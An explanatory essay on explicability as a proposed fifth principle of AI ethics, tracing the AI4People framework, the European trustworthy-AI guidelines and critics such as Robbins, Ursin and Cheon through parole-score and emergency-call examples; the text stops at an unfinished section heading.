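# Explicability as a Fifth Principle of AI Ethics: The AI4People Proposal and Its Critics

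## What AI4People proposed and what explicability means

Explicability is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics that people must be able to find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The term in this sense comes from AI4People, a European initiative that began in February 2018 under the Atomium–European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy. Its twelve-member scientific committee, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, published its conclusions that November in the journal *Minds and Machines*. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) proposed five principles for AI and twenty recommendations. Four of the principles are long-established in medical ethics, and explicability is the addition. Critics dispute whether it is a principle in its own right, and the philosopher Scott Robbins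 argued in 2019 that it is misdirected.

AI4People added explicability out of concern about opaque systems. People cannot tell why an opaque system produced a given output, even with access to its code. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, produces many such systems. Floridi and colleagues feared a "black box" mentality, in which people come to regard these systems as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control.

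### Four medical principles and a remainder

The four older principles come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and the approach that reasons about medical ethics from them is called principlism. Beneficence is the duty to do good, which in medicine means acting for the patient's benefit. Non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm. Autonomy is the right of individuals to choose their own medical treatment. Justice is fair treatment for all, and in medicine it mostly concerns who gets scarce or experimental care.

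The committee started from six recent sets of existing principles and compared them with the four principles of medical ethics, reasoning that bioethics is the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics. The six sets yielded 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls (2019) later explained in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that they reached this number by leaving out five of the 23 Asilomar principles, because these concerned research practice, and keeping only three of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets.

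Most of the 47 fitted under the four medical headings. What did not fit had to do with understanding AI systems and holding someone to account for them, and the six groups had no common word for it. The committee reported their terms as follows:

- Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference and the Future of Life Institute: "transparency"
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version, from the engineers' association IEEE (December 2017): "transparency" and "accountability"
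- Statement of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (March 2018): "accountability"
- Report of the UK House of Lords AI committee (April 2018): "intelligibility"
- Tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups: "understandable and interpretable"
- Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal (November 2017): no term

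Floridi and colleagues wrote that all six documents refer to the need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account, but they named a term for only five. The missing term, for the Montreal Declaration, is a small weakness in their argument. The closest line they quoted from the Declaration is about developers who "should assume their responsibility", and they listed it under non-maleficence. In a 2019 table, Floridi and Cowls credited the Declaration with all five principles, again without giving its term for explicability. They also changed the European Group's term from "accountability" to "transparency".

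That change matters because the two words have quite different meanings. A company could publish all its code and still have nobody who answers for the results, and a court could hold a company liable without anyone knowing how its product reached a decision. So although the remainder is real, the committee chose to treat it as one principle rather than two.

### Two questions under one word

The committee defined explicability as both intelligibility, the answer to "how does it work?", and accountability, the answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" The first is the epistemological sense, which concerns knowledge, and the second is the ethical sense. Explicability is therefore broader than explainability, the more common term in computer science, which refers only to whether people can explain a system's outputs, because of its design or with the help of an added method.

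The case for a new principle starts from a problem with the comparison to medicine. In a hospital, it is usually clear who prescribes the treatment and who receives it. The six groups described the relationship between people and AI less consistently. Some wrote of AI itself contributing to justice, others of its *development* doing so, and the House of Lords committee wrote of citizens flourishing "alongside" AI. Floridi and colleagues asked whether humans are the patient receiving the "treatment" of AI, the doctor prescribing it, or both. They answered that "we" could be either, depending on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity designs these technologies, which are changing the daily lives of nearly everyone else, and often only experts, if anyone, can understand how they work.

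The authors call this the core justification for the fifth principle, though they largely leave the reader to infer its last step. The argument seems to be as follows. The medical principles assume a practitioner who understands the treatment well enough to judge it, and whom others can find if it goes wrong. Neither assumption is safe with AI. The official who applies a system may understand it no better than the person it affects, and several organisations may have contributed to it. AI ethics therefore has to explicitly require the understanding and accountability that medical ethics could mostly assume.

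Floridi and colleagues then present explicability as the principle that enables the other four. They argue that beneficence and non-maleficence both depend on it because nobody can ensure that AI does good and avoids harm without knowing what benefits and harms it brings to society, and how.

When people adopt AI, they willingly give up some of their power to decide. To protect their autonomy, the committee wants them to keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. They need explicability to make that choice, because they have to know how the system would act in their place.

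Of the arguments for the four principles, only the one for justice uses accountability as well as intelligibility. When an outcome is bad, the people and organisations that developed and deployed the system must answer for it. This requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose", so on this account accountability depends on intelligibility.

### A parole score

The committee gives automated parole decisions as one example of AI that is commonplace but still significant. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) point out in *From What to How* that courts and boards in the United States commonly use a score called COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, in pretrial, parole and sentencing decisions. Suppose a parole board receives a score of eight out of ten for a prisoner and refuses release. The board is the decision-maker and the prisoner is the decision subject.

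"How does it work?" can be a question about the scoring system in general or about a particular score. The board would want to know what the score predicts (a new arrest or a new conviction), which data go into it and how often it is wrong. The prisoner would want to know why this score was an eight. If the answer wrongly includes a missed appointment with a probation officer, the prisoner has something to contest, which the number alone would not provide.

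The question "Who is responsible for the way it works?" is about more than the board. The board must answer for refusing release, but it did not design the score. A company trained the system, an agency bought it and perhaps chose the cut-off, and a clerk typed in the prisoner's record.

Of the four principles, applying beneficence means checking whether the score helps people, for example by reducing crime after release or by allowing earlier release for people who would otherwise have stayed inside. Applying non-maleficence means checking whom it harms, above all prisoners it keeps locked up who would not have reoffended. Both checks require comparing scores with what happened afterwards. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did this kind of research on COMPAS in 2018 and, according to Morley and colleagues, found it no more accurate or fair than predictions by people with little or no criminal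 justice expertise. Such a comparison can be made without examining how the system works internally, which suggests that some of the understanding these two principles need can come from testing rather than from explaining any single score.

It is harder to say how autonomy applies. The board exercises autonomy when it decides how far to rely on the score and when to overrule it, and it can hardly do that well without knowing how the score treats similar cases. But the prisoner, whose liberty is at stake, never chose to delegate anything. The committee's formula, that "our" decision about who should decide must be an informed one, therefore fits the board much better than the prisoner. The word "our" obscures this difference, which raises the patient-or-doctor question again.

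Justice requires both halves of explicability, because nobody can say who is responsible for the remedy without knowing the cause. If the eight came from a typing error, the prison office should correct it. If it came from a pattern in the training data that penalises people from certain neighbourhoods, the company has a defect to repair and other prisoners may have a claim too.

### What the committee asked for in practice

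Three of the twenty recommendations propose ways for institutions to implement explicability. Under Recommendation 4, policy makers would develop a framework that lets individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially after unwanted consequences. The committee expected different industries to need different frameworks, and wanted professional associations to develop them with experts in science, business, law and ethics. AI4People later appointed seven committees to study how to put trustworthy AI into practice in particular sectors, including healthcare, insurance and legal services.

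Recommendation 4 covers only AI systems that make "socially significant decisions". A parole score surely qualifies and a film recommendation presumably does not, but the committee gave no test for the cases in between. It is also unclear whether an explanation of "the decision-making process" would give the prisoner the reasons for his score of eight or only a general description of how the scoring works.

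In Recommendation 5, the committee called for legal procedures and better computing infrastructure in the justice system so that judges can scrutinise algorithmic decisions. It gave the example of disclosing sensitive commercial information in intellectual property litigation. The same issue arises in parole cases if the vendor treats its model as a trade secret. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, the committee suggested technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A court could learn, for example, that a system applied the same rule to everyone without learning anything about the rule itself. Such a proof may establish that the system is trustworthy, but it does little to make the system intelligible.

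Recommendation 7 calls for a widely accessible process to remedy or compensate for wrongs that AI causes, with "a clear and comprehensive allocation of accountability to humans and/or organisations". The committee pointed to the aerospace industry as a model for handling failures thoroughly. It listed as options an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints procedure similar to a freedom of information request, and compulsory liability insurance for certain classes of product. It expected any of these to rely on the framework from Recommendation 4, so explanation comes before redress, as it does in the argument about justice.

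### The 2019 restatement and the European guidelines

When Floridi and Cowls restated the framework in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, they kept the definition of explicability but added that a system should be intelligible both to non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and to experts, such as product designers and engineers. An explanation of the parole score that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a prisoner.

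They also published their criteria for choosing the six documents, which had to be recent, relevant to society as a whole, and from reputable bodies with many kinds of stakeholder. They cautioned that all six came from global initiatives or from within Western liberal democracies, so the agreement among them could reflect a narrow sample. Morley and colleagues observed that principles published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 closely resemble the common framework, which weakens that worry a little. But Morley and colleagues still called the consensus "fragile", because the bodies use slightly different words and may not mean the same things by them.

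By then the framework had reached European policy. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, less than a month after the AI4People paper. The group adopted all five principles and credited AI4People with the concept of explicability, although it defined the term in a footnote as intelligibility plus "explainability". Under the motto "Operate transparently", the group asked for systems that people with different levels of expertise can understand, and for openness about the intentions of those who build and deploy them. The draft also allowed individuals to request evidence of the baseline parameters and instructions behind an AI decision.

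The speed is less surprising given that the two bodies shared members. Floridi belonged to both, as Floridi and Cowls disclosed, and so did Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, whom Floridi and colleagues list as members of the AI4People committee. Because a third of the committee sat on the expert group, the group's adoption of explicability is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of independent agreement.

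After a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Its four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence, which came from medical ethics, is no longer a separate principle. The group wanted transparent processes, open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to those directly and indirectly affected. Its reason was that people cannot properly challenge a decision without such information.

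AI4People's principle of explicability combines intelligibility and accountability, but the European guidelines separate them. The guidelines translate their principles into seven requirements, including transparency, which they link to explicability, and accountability, which they link to fairness. Explicability in the guidelines is therefore mostly about intelligibility.

According to the group, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences would be if the output were wrong. The group contrasts shopping recommendations, where errors raise little ethical concern, with systems that evaluate whether to release a convicted person on parole. It treats the need for explicability as a matter of degree, whereas AI4People's Recommendation 4 covered only "socially significant decisions".

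The group also conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output or which combination of inputs led to it. For such "black box" systems it accepted traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. A parole board could then meet the principle even if it could not explain to a prisoner why the system gave a score of eight. The prisoner would get a record of the data and model version that produced the score, an auditor with access to both, and a frank statement of how often such scores are wrong.

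## Whether explicability is a principle or follows from the other four

AI4People presented explicability as the principle that enables the other four, and critics have used that description against it. If people need explicability only in order to satisfy beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, then those four may already require it, and a fifth principle would add nothing. The argument runs as follows:

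1. A moral principle is a general norm about a final end, meaning something worth pursuing for its own sake.
2. Explicability matters only as a means to the ends of the other four principles.
3. Explicability is therefore not a principle.

The first premise depends heavily on the words "final end". Beauchamp and Childress define a principle less strictly, as a general norm, or group of norms, for guiding and evaluating conduct. "Make algorithms as explainable as possible" seems to qualify, since programmers can follow it. The critics respond that people want explainable algorithms so that they can hold someone responsible for doing harm or acting unjustly, and the other principles already cover harm and injustice.

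Beauchamp holds that principles support more specific rules, though one cannot simply deduce the rules from them. He cites the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement on research ethics, in which respect for persons supports the guidelines on informed consent, beneficence those on assessing risks and benefits, and justice those on selecting research subjects. The critics in effect treat explicability as a rule of this kind, like informed consent, which hardly anyone considers optional just because it rests on a more general principle.

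### Deriving the duties in radiology

The second premise requires someone to derive explicability from the other four principles. Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger attempted this in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021). They searched for statements on AI by radiological associations and found seven that qualified, from 2018 to 2020. All seven called for radiologists to understand these systems and gave the systems' opacity as a reason. Their other reasons varied. A Canadian working group feared a public backlash. The French radiologists held that a diagnosis needs a justification, and ruled out using any algorithm, even for a second opinion, if the physician cannot explain its result to the patient.

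None of the seven explicitly invoked the four principles, so Ursin and colleagues had to make the connection themselves. They derived these duties:

- From non-maleficence and beneficence, doctors must explain how they reached a conclusion, which assures patients that a human is overseeing the machine. Doctors can also insist that manufacturers build explicable systems, because they cannot otherwise fulfil their own duty to avoid harm.
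- From autonomy, doctors must inform patients well enough for them to consent, in a dialogue that aims at mutual understanding. This applies even when no treatment exists, since patients may still want to know what is wrong and how someone assessed it.
- From justice, doctors must give patients similar opportunities to clear up their doubts. Patients can also demand a justification when a decision denies them care that they could reasonably expect.

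The duties from autonomy and justice don't fit the second premise very well. Ursin and colleagues accept that patients may value a correct procedure whatever its outcome, so explicability is not only a means. A critic can adopt a weaker premise, that every moral reason for explicability falls under one of the four principles. That would make a fifth principle superfluous, but it would no longer show that explicability is the wrong kind of thing to be a principle.

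The derivation also works better for intelligibility than for accountability. Ursin and colleagues mostly discuss what a doctor owes a patient, and the associations they studied assume that the radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. In the parole case, it is hard to tell who is responsible at all. Justice may well require an answer there too, but seven radiology documents cannot establish that.

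Ursin and colleagues also objected on practical grounds, arguing that each added principle dilutes the others and makes it harder to follow how they interact. Public health ethics has a framework with seven principles, global health nursing has one with ten, and a proposal for governing AI in nuclear medicine has sixteen. Ursin and colleagues still wanted doctors to use the concept of explicability, because it reminds them that communicating takes more effort than disclosing. A later paper by Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, distinguished four levels of explicability that matter for informed consent and showed how developers could reach them.

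### An epistemic requirement

In 2022, other critics extended the conclusion from medicine to AI ethics in general. They described explainability as an epistemic requirement, meaning something people must know before they can fulfil a principle. They modelled this on Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an act only if they control it and are aware of what they are doing. They also described explainability as a derived demand, which arises when someone works out what a general principle means in a particular case. For example, the most basic principle of justice is to treat equals equally. A parole board that has no idea which factors affect a score cannot tell whether the score treats equals equally, so justice requires some explanation of it.

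Beneficence is harder to fit into the argument that explicability follows from the other four principles, because the most accurate system may also be opaque. A hospital choosing between accuracy and explainability seems to face a conflict between two principles, which would make explainability one of them. The critics reply that beneficence conflicts instead with whichever of autonomy, justice or non-maleficence made the explanation necessary. Where none of them did, as perhaps with software that optimises traffic lights, there is no conflict and the lack of an explanation may not matter.

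They doubt, however, that anyone can easily identify such cases. Suppose software moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. This looks harmless because the patients at the back only wait longer, but the software might keep putting the same group there. If people need explanations even to find out whether they need explanations, the derived demand for explanation will almost always be present and begins to look much like a principle. The doubt seems overstated in this example, though, because the hospital could compare waiting times and outcomes between groups without knowing how the software ranks anyone.

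### What depends on the label

In most cases both sides would ask the same of a hospital. Ursin and colleagues, for example, reject a fifth principle but still conclude that opaque systems should not enter clinical practice without some degree of explicability. The disagreement matters when something other than an explanation can serve the same purpose.

Suppose the hospital's queueing software has passed large trials, audits have found no group at a disadvantage, and patients have agreed to its use knowing that nobody can explain its rankings. If the demand for explicability follows from the other four principles, it plausibly no longer applies, because the hospital has already achieved what the explanation was for. If explicability is an independent principle, the hospital must still count the missing explanation as a loss and give a reason for accepting it, such as the software's benefits.

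### A principle in the middle

One defender of the fifth principle, replying to these critics in 2023, rejected their first premise. In the early version of principlism, the four principles occupied a middle level between moral theories and practical decisions, rather than being the most general norms in ethics. They were meant to get around disputes between theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, may disagree about why harming patients is wrong and still agree on a principle against it. Beauchamp and Childress later derived their principles from common morality, the moral beliefs that people broadly share, which moved the principles closer to the most general level. The defender claims only that the tradition allows for mid-level principles, not that the early version was better.

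On this view, explicability is a mid-level principle. It is too technical to be part of common morality, but different moral theories can all endorse it. According to the defender, these theories agree that professionals can be held responsible for injustices and harms only if they understand their tools, since "ought" implies "can", and that knowingly using a tool one cannot understand is reckless. Explicability is also specific enough that developers and doctors can use it to decide what to do about AI before they try to apply the other four principles.

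The defender takes the precedent for a principle about other principles from medical ethics. In *Principlism and moral dilemmas*, DeMarco (2005) proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to the original four, which calls for the mutual enhancement of basic moral values. When two principles might conflict, people must try to prevent the conflict, not just choose one principle and regret or compensate for the damage to the other. DeMarco held that the four principles do not imply this duty, because it is about them. The defender argues that explicability is similar, since it states what people must know, and who must answer to whom, before they can fulfil the four. Explicability can also be subordinate to the other principles and still be a principle itself. The British bioethicist Raanan Gillon, for example, ranks autonomy first among the four without denying that the others are principles.

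This is a good answer to the claim that an enabling principle is a contradiction in terms, but it is less convincing on two other points. Moral theories do not obviously agree that using a poorly understood tool is reckless. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and a utilitarian would mainly ask whether the drugs had passed their trials. The precedent is also limited, because DeMarco's principle applies wherever moral values conflict, whereas explicability concerns one technology. Nor does a proposal to add a principle show that the addition was justified.

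The queueing software is also a problem for this defence. If explicability exists to make the other four principles achievable, and the hospital has satisfied them without it, it is hard to see what explicability would still contribute. The defence may therefore show that explicability can be called a principle without showing that it has any weight of its own.

The five-principle view still has supporters. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) accepts that the four medical principles adapt fairly well to AI, but compares them with other recognised AI principles and concludes that explicability is also necessary. The reductionists would agree that guidelines commonly include explicability, but they dispute how it relates to the other four principles.

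### One principle too few

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that one added principle is too few. In *A Comparative Assessment and Synthesis of Twenty Ethics Codes on AI*, Christen, Heitz and Loi (2020) wanted to add control, transparency and accountability to the four medical principles. The parole score shows why someone might separate these three. A vendor could publish its whole method while the board follows every score automatically, which would be transparency without control. Or the board could be free to overrule scores while nobody is accountable for the faulty ones.

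AI4People assumed that the two halves of explicability support each other. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued that they can also conflict. They criticized post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque system has given its output. They think such explanations can misdirect blame in two ways.

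Explanations may lead people to blame the system. On one philosophical account, blaming someone is a response to the reasons for which they acted, and a system that supplies reasons can appear to act on them. Explanations may also lead people to blame the person the decision is about. A rejected loan applicant may learn which changes would have led to approval. This appears to put the applicant in control, so a further rejection looks like their own fault, even if the explanation names something they cannot change, such as a lack of collateral. Companies choose what the explanations contain, and Lima and colleagues warn that they could use this power to make scapegoats of the system and the people subject to its decisions.

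The evidence for this is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but that research concerns AI in general. They infer the additional effect of explanations from studies of how people judge reasons, intentions and ability. The conflict is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size. Lima and colleagues still want AI decisions to be explained, preferably by using interpretable systems, which people can follow without a separate method and which keep the designers' choices visible. They also want binding regulation so that designers cannot escape responsibility.

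The risk that explanations obscure who is responsible is a reason to check intelligibility and accountability separately. If a company had to satisfy only one combined principle, it could present such explanations as proof of accountability.

### A duty to two groups of people

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, keeps explicability as a single principle but asks what kind of duty it imposes and who can claim it. Cheon argues that the duty is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case, as is usually true of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. It applies when machine learning is used in morally significant situations, and Cheon concentrates on those in which a system assesses people's abilities or character in ways that affect their lives, as in sentencing or job interviews. The duty falls on everyone involved in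 designing, building and using the system. Developers must make the system explicable, the organisations that commission it must require them to do so, and regulators must ensure that this happens.

Several things can override the duty to explain. In medical diagnosis, accuracy may matter more, and in an emergency there may be no time for a detailed explanation. Explaining a hiring decision in full might expose sensitive information about an applicant. A simple, readable model can even be less fair if it relies on factors that stand in for race or gender. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. This condition is demanding, and it is unclear how a prisoner facing a parole board could freely give or refuse consent.

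According to Cheon, both the decision-maker and the decision subject can claim an explanation, for different reasons. A judge or doctor needs to understand a system's abilities and limits to decide freely whether to accept its output. Decision subjects need to know whether their trust in the system is warranted. To be trustworthy in Cheon's sense, a party must be competent and must also respond to the interests of those who rely on it. Software cannot respond to their interests, so Cheon applies the test to the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions. Decision subjects expect this arrangement to treat them fairly, and opacity makes it hard to check whether it does.

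Robbins argued that explanations are for decision-makers only, because a rejected loan applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio was the cause may not know whether that is a good reason. Cheon replies that this shows only that an explanation may not be enough for the applicant, who could still need one.

Cheon's proposal does not quite settle whether explicability is an independent principle. Cheon calls it instrumental to autonomy and trustworthiness, which reductionists could accept. Cheon also says that nobody needs to explain how a pill works if it is safe and effective and people know when to take it. In that case the duty to explain never arises because its purposes have already been met, as we would expect if the duty derived from other principles. In the diagnosis example, by contrast, the duty exists but accuracy overrides it. Cheon's account seems to contain both kinds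 of case, and the label "prima facie duty" fits only the second.

### Opaque clinicians

A principle of explicability also invites comparison with human decision-makers. The 2023 defender of the fifth principle put the objection as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If explicability is a principle, then unintelligible and unaccountable decision-making anywhere in medicine violates principlist ethics.
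2. Clinicians regularly make decisions in this way.
3. So if explicability is a principle, clinicians regularly violate principlist ethics.

Accepting the conclusion would mean condemning much of ordinary medicine because of a worry about software. The defender compares this to a dermatology ethicist criticising doctors in every specialty based on an analysis of skin grafts. But limiting the principle to AI looks like a double standard if clinicians are just as opaque.

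Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed findings on human decisions and concluded that many have serious transparency problems. People rely on intuition and hunches, and the reasons they give afterwards often differ from what moved them. Zerilli and colleagues worried that critics of AI overestimate how transparent people can be, and so hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard.

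The defender rejects the second premise. Clinicians may be unable to report their reasons accurately, but they formed their habits of judgment in training, where they absorbed the norms of their profession. Other people can study those norms and find reasons that the clinician cannot state. AI systems also contain traces of human reasoning, because people choose the features, label the training data and set the thresholds, but these choices are not reliably linked to socially tested norms. An opponent might insist that the decision-maker must give the reasons in person. The defender answers that this demand is itself a double standard, because an explanation that others discover can be just as useful for correcting an injustice as one that the clinician offers.

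This answer works better for patterns than for single decisions. Professional norms may explain why doctors tend to take one group's pain less seriously, but they may not explain why a particular doctor sent a patient home. The patient, like the prisoner with a score of eight, usually wants to know why that single decision was made.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, openly defend a double standard. If algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, the first premise fails, because the principle can apply to AI without applying to clinicians. They call for the higher standard in only two kinds of situations, so their position does not necessarily cover every medical system. The two answers also differ about a doctor whose decision nobody can reconstruct, even from the norms of the profession. Under the social explanation, the doctor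 has no excuse and has violated the principle, whereas under a double standard the principle need not apply to the doctor.

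## Robbins's argument that the principle is misdirected

The comparison between clinicians and AI assumes that people can sensibly demand explicability from a whole class of decision-makers. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects this assumption and opposes a principle that requires AI to be explicable. Robbins agrees that nobody should refuse a loan or lengthen a prison sentence without being able to give reasons, but traces that duty to the harm the decision could do, whatever process produced it. Robbins also accepts that explanations can be useful. A meteorologist might learn something from a forecasting system that came with explanations, but would do nothing wrong by using one that did not.

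### What an explanation is for

Robbins first asks what a principle of explicability is supposed to achieve. One possible purpose is to find out what went wrong after an accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a barrier. Robbins thinks this is too narrow, because an algorithm may wrongly refuse someone a loan without that person ever learning that anything went wrong. The broader purpose is to make sure that outputs don't rest on unethical considerations, such as race, or irrelevant ones, such as a star sign. A person who knows which considerations led to an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Robbins calls this ability meaningful human control.

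The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted humans to remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. Other philosophers define it differently. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, for example, require that a system's decisions track human values and that people can trace responsibility for its outcomes to human beings. Robbins claims only that his definition is the one people presuppose when they demand explicable AI, not that it is the best one.

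This purpose rules out several kinds of explanation. If the parole board asks why a prisoner scored eight, it learns nothing from hearing that the prisoner's data resembled training data with a high-risk label, since that is true of every high score. A good track record doesn't answer the question either. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, no nurse would accept the surgeon's record as a justification. The board needs all the considerations that contributed to the score, and only those, in a form that lets it judge whether they justify the result. If a system flagged a man as dangerous because of his race, that explanation would not justify the label even if he really were dangerous.

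Robbins concludes that the explanation should go to the person using the system. A heat map showing which parts of a brain scan led to a tumour diagnosis helps the physician but is probably useless to the patient. People affected by a decision should sometimes get explanations too, so that they can contest errors or learn what to change, but Robbins treats these as separate goals that do not establish control.

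Cheon's reply that decision subjects may still need an explanation seems right, and the parole case raises another difficulty for Robbins's argument. The board can judge whether a missed appointment is relevant, but it may need the prisoner to point out that he kept the appointment. If control includes the ability to catch such errors, the decision-maker may need the decision subject to see the explanation too.

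### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins first objects that the principle requires AI itself to be explicable, when the requirement should apply to particular decisions. Robbins's daughter has to explain herself when she hits her brother, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. Only some of what children do calls for a justification, so it would be odd to conclude from the hitting that children should be "explicable".

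Robbins thinks the same is true of AI. Banks use machine learning to detect card fraud, and a suspicious transaction locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer makes the final decision, so the bank should judge the system by whether it does better than the alternatives. Requiring the system to explain its decisions could force the bank to use a weaker one for no benefit.

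Robbins acknowledges that AI4People's Recommendation 4 already covers only "socially significant decisions". But he argues that anyone who spells out this limit is sorting decisions into those that need explanations and those that don't, after which the principle "will no longer have anything to do with artificial intelligence".

This last step is too quick. Suppose a duty to explain applies to every refusal of a loan, whether a person or a machine makes it. A manager can usually ask a loan officer for reasons afterwards, even if the answer is imperfect. If an opaque system refuses the loan, the bank may be unable to recover any reasons, so it has to deal with the problem before using the system. A general duty about decisions can therefore have special consequences for AI. Robbins draws one such consequence, that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation,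 which is stricter than anything AI4People proposed. For these decisions, Robbins would allow only older forms of automation, in which programmers write the considerations into the code.

European law considers both the effect of a decision and the process behind it, whereas Robbins treats them as alternatives and favours the effect. Robbins quotes Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, as the source of what many call a "right to explanation". The recital concerns decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based "solely on automated processing". Article 22, the binding provision, sets the same two conditions, so it does not apply when a clerk refuses a loan after personally considering the application.

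Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Robbins cites a paper, co-written by Floridi, arguing that it does not. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

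Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the idea to many decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output, if those decisions significantly affect someone. It concerns the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The ruling and Article 86 show that a rule can be limited to significant decisions and still be about AI. They don't show that Robbins is wrong about ethics, since a legislature can put a duty in the wrong place. Both also give the explanation to the person subject to the decision, whom Robbins considers the wrong recipient if the aim is control.

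### An alert on emergency calls

The second objection is that a general requirement would keep useful systems out of use even where they carry little risk. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie without explaining its moves, and the lack of an explanation harmed nobody. Robbins's more serious example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster.

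Robbins argues that this software for detecting cardiac arrest cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses a case, and the outcome would have been the same without it. He concludes that people should judge the software by its accuracy, not by the reasons for its output, and objects that a principle of explicability would forbid its use.

Robbins partly retracts the claim about harm in a footnote. He credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software raises an alert, and so miss cases they would have caught on their own. Robbins also concedes that it would be very hard to show that any algorithm carries no risk.

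A randomised trial in Copenhagen later tested alerts of this kind. The system transcribed each call and estimated from the words whether someone was in cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that it gave no explanations for its predictions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned the calls that the system flagged between September 2018 and December 2019 to have the alert either shown to the dispatcher or suppressed. After exclusions, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained for analysis.

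The alerts made no significant difference. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, and took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Yet the model itself did better than the dispatchers, who often did not act on its alerts. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, a smaller lead than Robbins's figures suggest. It was also about 20 seconds faster in the group that saw alerts.

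The dispatchers had some reason to be cautious, because about 82% of the alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but also sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% in such dispatches. Robbins's worst case leaves out the harm the software can cause when an ambulance answering a false alarm is unavailable to someone else, although that risk looks small beside the possible benefit.

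The trial provides little evidence about the worry in the footnote. Dispatchers in the control group recognised most cardiac arrests even though the software showed them no alert, which is mildly reassuring. But the trial had no comparison group working without the system. Blomberg and colleagues also randomised only the calls the software had flagged, which left out the calls that matter most here, those in which it missed a cardiac arrest.

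Robbins is right that people can test a system like this without explanations, since the trial did so. But the result makes it harder to argue that only accuracy matters, because a model that outperformed the dispatchers did not improve their performance. An explanation might have helped them tell true alerts from false ones. Blomberg and colleagues instead suggest more training for dispatchers and fewer false alarms, and the trial did not test whether explanations would have worked better.

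The principle also probably would not forbid such a system. Robbins's objection applies to the more sweeping versions, such as the Public Voice coalition's right of all individuals to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them. Robbins doubts that these principles were meant to cover all AI, but complains that their wording either does so or leaves the limits unclear. The European guidelines, at least, allow a hospital or ambulance service to rely on traceability and auditing where nobody can explain an individual output.

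Robbins's other medical example, software that classifies moles as malignant or benign, is less convincing as a low-risk case. Robbins notes that a malignant label leads to a biopsy. But a benign label may mean that nobody takes a biopsy, and if the software has replaced a dermatologist's judgment, it may miss a cancer that the dermatologist would have found. Robbins recognises that such software performs worse on dark skin, and treats this as a performance failure unrelated to explanation. Robbins seems right about this problem, because comparing results between groups would reveal it, as with the queueing software.

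### The catch-22

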